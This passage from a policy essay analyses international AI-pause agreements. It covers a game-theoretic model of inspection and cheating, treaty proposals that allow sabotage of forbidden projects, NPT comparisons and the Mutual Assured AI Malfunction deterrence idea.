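Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both keep the agreement, before the cost of monitoring. If one cheats and is not caught in time, it receives 3.2. If inspectors catch it in time, the other country restarts its own programme and both end up in a race, with a payoff of 1 each. These payoffs are assumptions, and they rank the outcomes in the same order as the two-state example without inspection.

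A country considering cheating will compare the 2.5 it gets from complying with the average payoff from cheating. If the chance of getting caught is 32 per cent, that average is 0.68 × 3.2 + 0.32 × 1, or about 2.5. Inspectors therefore need at least a 32 per cent chance of detecting a cheat before it can catch up. Relatively light monitoring is enough if they have 12 months, but they need more than twice as much if they have less than half that time.

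| Time since the pause began | Time the follower needs to catch up | Cost of enough monitoring | What the agreement is worth after that cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 months | 12.0 months | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 12 months | 8.6 months | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 months | 7.1 months | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 months | 5.7 months | 1.80 | 0.70 |

Since racing is worth 1, each country will accept a monitoring cost of at most 1.5. Monitoring reaches that limit 18.9 months into the pause, when the follower needs 6.9 months to catch up. At 24 months it would cost 1.8, and both countries would rather race. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed a five-year pause, from 2035 to 2040. On Gan's figures, a pause that long would require either a slower change in the follower's catch-up time or cheaper monitoring.

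The date depends heavily on the assumptions. If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement lasts at least until month 31.8, and if monitoring costs twice as much, the countries never reach an agreement. If the leader has to wait two months before it can restart its programme, the date moves forward to month 10.9. If the two countries verifiably do the same safety research as well as pausing, the agreement becomes more valuable to both and lasts until month 25.5.

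More evenly matched countries have less time to respond. A follower that is still six months behind, but has as much compute as the leader and relies entirely on its own research, would catch up in 4.4 months. No agreement could begin at the original monitoring cost. If China is close to this position, monitoring would have to improve before a pause.

A larger American lead would give inspectors more time, but an agreement that mainly benefited the leader would give the follower more reason to cheat. If the leader expected a race to give it 55 per cent of the control over AI, instead of half, the limit would fall from month 18.9 to month 10.8. The Baruch Plan had the same problem, because the United States was ahead and wanted terms that kept it ahead. An American government that used chip controls to widen its lead and then proposed a freeze could expect a similar response from Beijing.

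Gan's model includes the financial cost of monitoring but leaves out risks that matter in practice, such as false alarms by inspectors and the exposure of military secrets. Gan also assumes that a temporary lead is valuable in itself. In the main example, a follower that cheated from the start would overtake the leader during a three-year pause, but the leader would still finish first after restarting. If all that matters is who finishes first, the cheating would not have succeeded.

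The result also comes partly from letting chips accumulate. If compute stopped growing during the pause, the time needed to catch up would stay the same. Scher and colleagues would let their council limit the number of AI chips produced each year, partly to prevent a rapid breakout. Such a limit would slow the fall in catch-up time that Gan describes. Governments could also check it more easily than a ban on small experiments, because few factories can make the chips.

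### Countries that refuse to join

Even if the United States and China kept an agreement perfectly, it would not be enough for long. Scher and colleagues think the next closest country or company could catch up within a couple of years. They want every country to join, and expect the United States and China to use their influence to persuade most of them. Members could sell AI chips to one another if the chips stayed under monitoring, but normally could not sell them to countries outside the treaty.

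This resembles the bargain in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which offers peaceful nuclear technology to countries that accept inspections. Free Beacon argues that the bargain failed. It says there were five recognised nuclear states when the treaty took effect and four more countries have acquired the bomb since. In its view, American power and promises of protection did far more than the treaty to limit the spread of nuclear weapons.

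The count of four is right only if it includes South Africa and leaves out Israel. None of the four built a bomb while subject to the treaty's inspections. But Free Beacon has a point about American power. South Korea, already a treaty member, gave up a French plutonium plant under American pressure, and its interest in a bomb grew when American protection looked less certain.

Coe and Vaynman argue, however, that American power and the treaty depended on each other. The objection is therefore much stronger against a treaty without enforcement than against the proposals by Miotti and by Scher and colleagues, which both include ways to pressure outsiders.

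Free Beacon also doubts that Washington could offer countries a convincing guarantee in return for giving up AI. It argues that cyberattacks are already common, and that no sensible leader would give up the best defences and hope someone else would punish an attacker. But neither proposal would take away existing defensive tools. A government would have to give up future improvements, and it would want to know that potential attackers had done the same.

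The NPT slowed the spread of nuclear weapons, probably to a useful degree, although several countries stayed outside the treaty and built them. Scher and colleagues face a harder problem because they think a single superintelligence anywhere could kill everyone, so their treaty could not fail even once.

The draft therefore allows force. If diplomacy and sanctions failed, a member could sabotage a forbidden project with a cyberattack, seize its chips or bomb its data centre. The attacker would have to explain its purpose publicly and stop once the threat ended. It could not use the attack to take territory or overthrow a government, and other members would promise not to retaliate. The council would review each attack, but since its decisions require agreement between the United States and China, either could presumably block a finding against itself.

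Scher and colleagues cite as precedents the cyberattack that damaged Iran's centrifuges around 2010, the bombing of Iraq in 1998 and the strikes on Iran in June 2025. They say that precedents show only that governments can take such actions, not that the actions will work. This caution is necessary because Iraq had already ended its nuclear programme by 1998, and the 2025 strikes left inspectors unable to find Iran's enriched uranium. The draft also makes no exception for countries with nuclear weapons, against which a military strike would be far more dangerous.

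### Deterring a bid for dominance

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that rivals can restrain each other without a ban. On this view, any country that tries to dominate the world through AI threatens the others, because it might gain the ability to disarm them or lose control of its AI and endanger everyone. Rivals therefore have good reason to sabotage the project, and each government will hold back if it expects sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction.

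Hendrycks and colleagues think this situation already exists because AI projects are fairly easy to sabotage. Spies could quietly spoil a training run, and if that failed, a government could attack the data centre. To keep the arrangement stable, they want governments to make clear in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities and let rivals see more of what happens inside them. They would also restrict chips to keep advanced AI away from terrorists and small hostile states. The great powers could keep competing in AI as long as none tried for a monopoly.

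This proposal avoids much of the difficulty of a research ban. Rivals would not have to sign a treaty or count small experiments, and each could act on intelligence it gathered itself. It also doesn't depend on trust, which has been scarce in nuclear diplomacy.

But the threat of sabotage could provoke the conflict it is meant to prevent. Rendall and colleagues note that countries have started preventive wars because they feared a rival was about to gain a decisive advantage. They find it hard to imagine China or the United States attacking a nuclear power over work that looks harmless. But they think a government might take the risk if it saw a rival's AI rapidly improving itself, just as the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. A crisis over Taiwan, which makes many of the most advanced chips, would be especially dangerous.

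The comparison with nuclear deterrence is weakest on when to act. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, and the victim can retaliate afterwards. A country that wanted to stop a bid for AI dominance would have to act before the project succeeded, when the bid might look much like ordinary commercial research. The country could start a war over a commercial product, or wait until sabotage was no longer possible.

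Greater openness would help prevent such mistakes, but it would also show rivals what to attack. The same problem helped defeat the Baruch Plan, and Iranian politicians now say that supervision helped their enemies find targets. A government that expected sabotage would have reason to hide its data centres or put them underground.

How well sabotage worked would depend a good deal on the target. A large data centre is more like the reactor that Israel destroyed in Syria than like a centrifuge workshop, so destroying one could delay a project that needed enormous computing power. Small experiments would be easier to move and conceal, as enrichment was in Iraq after the raid on Osirak. Attacks on large sites would also give researchers more reason to look for methods that didn't need them.
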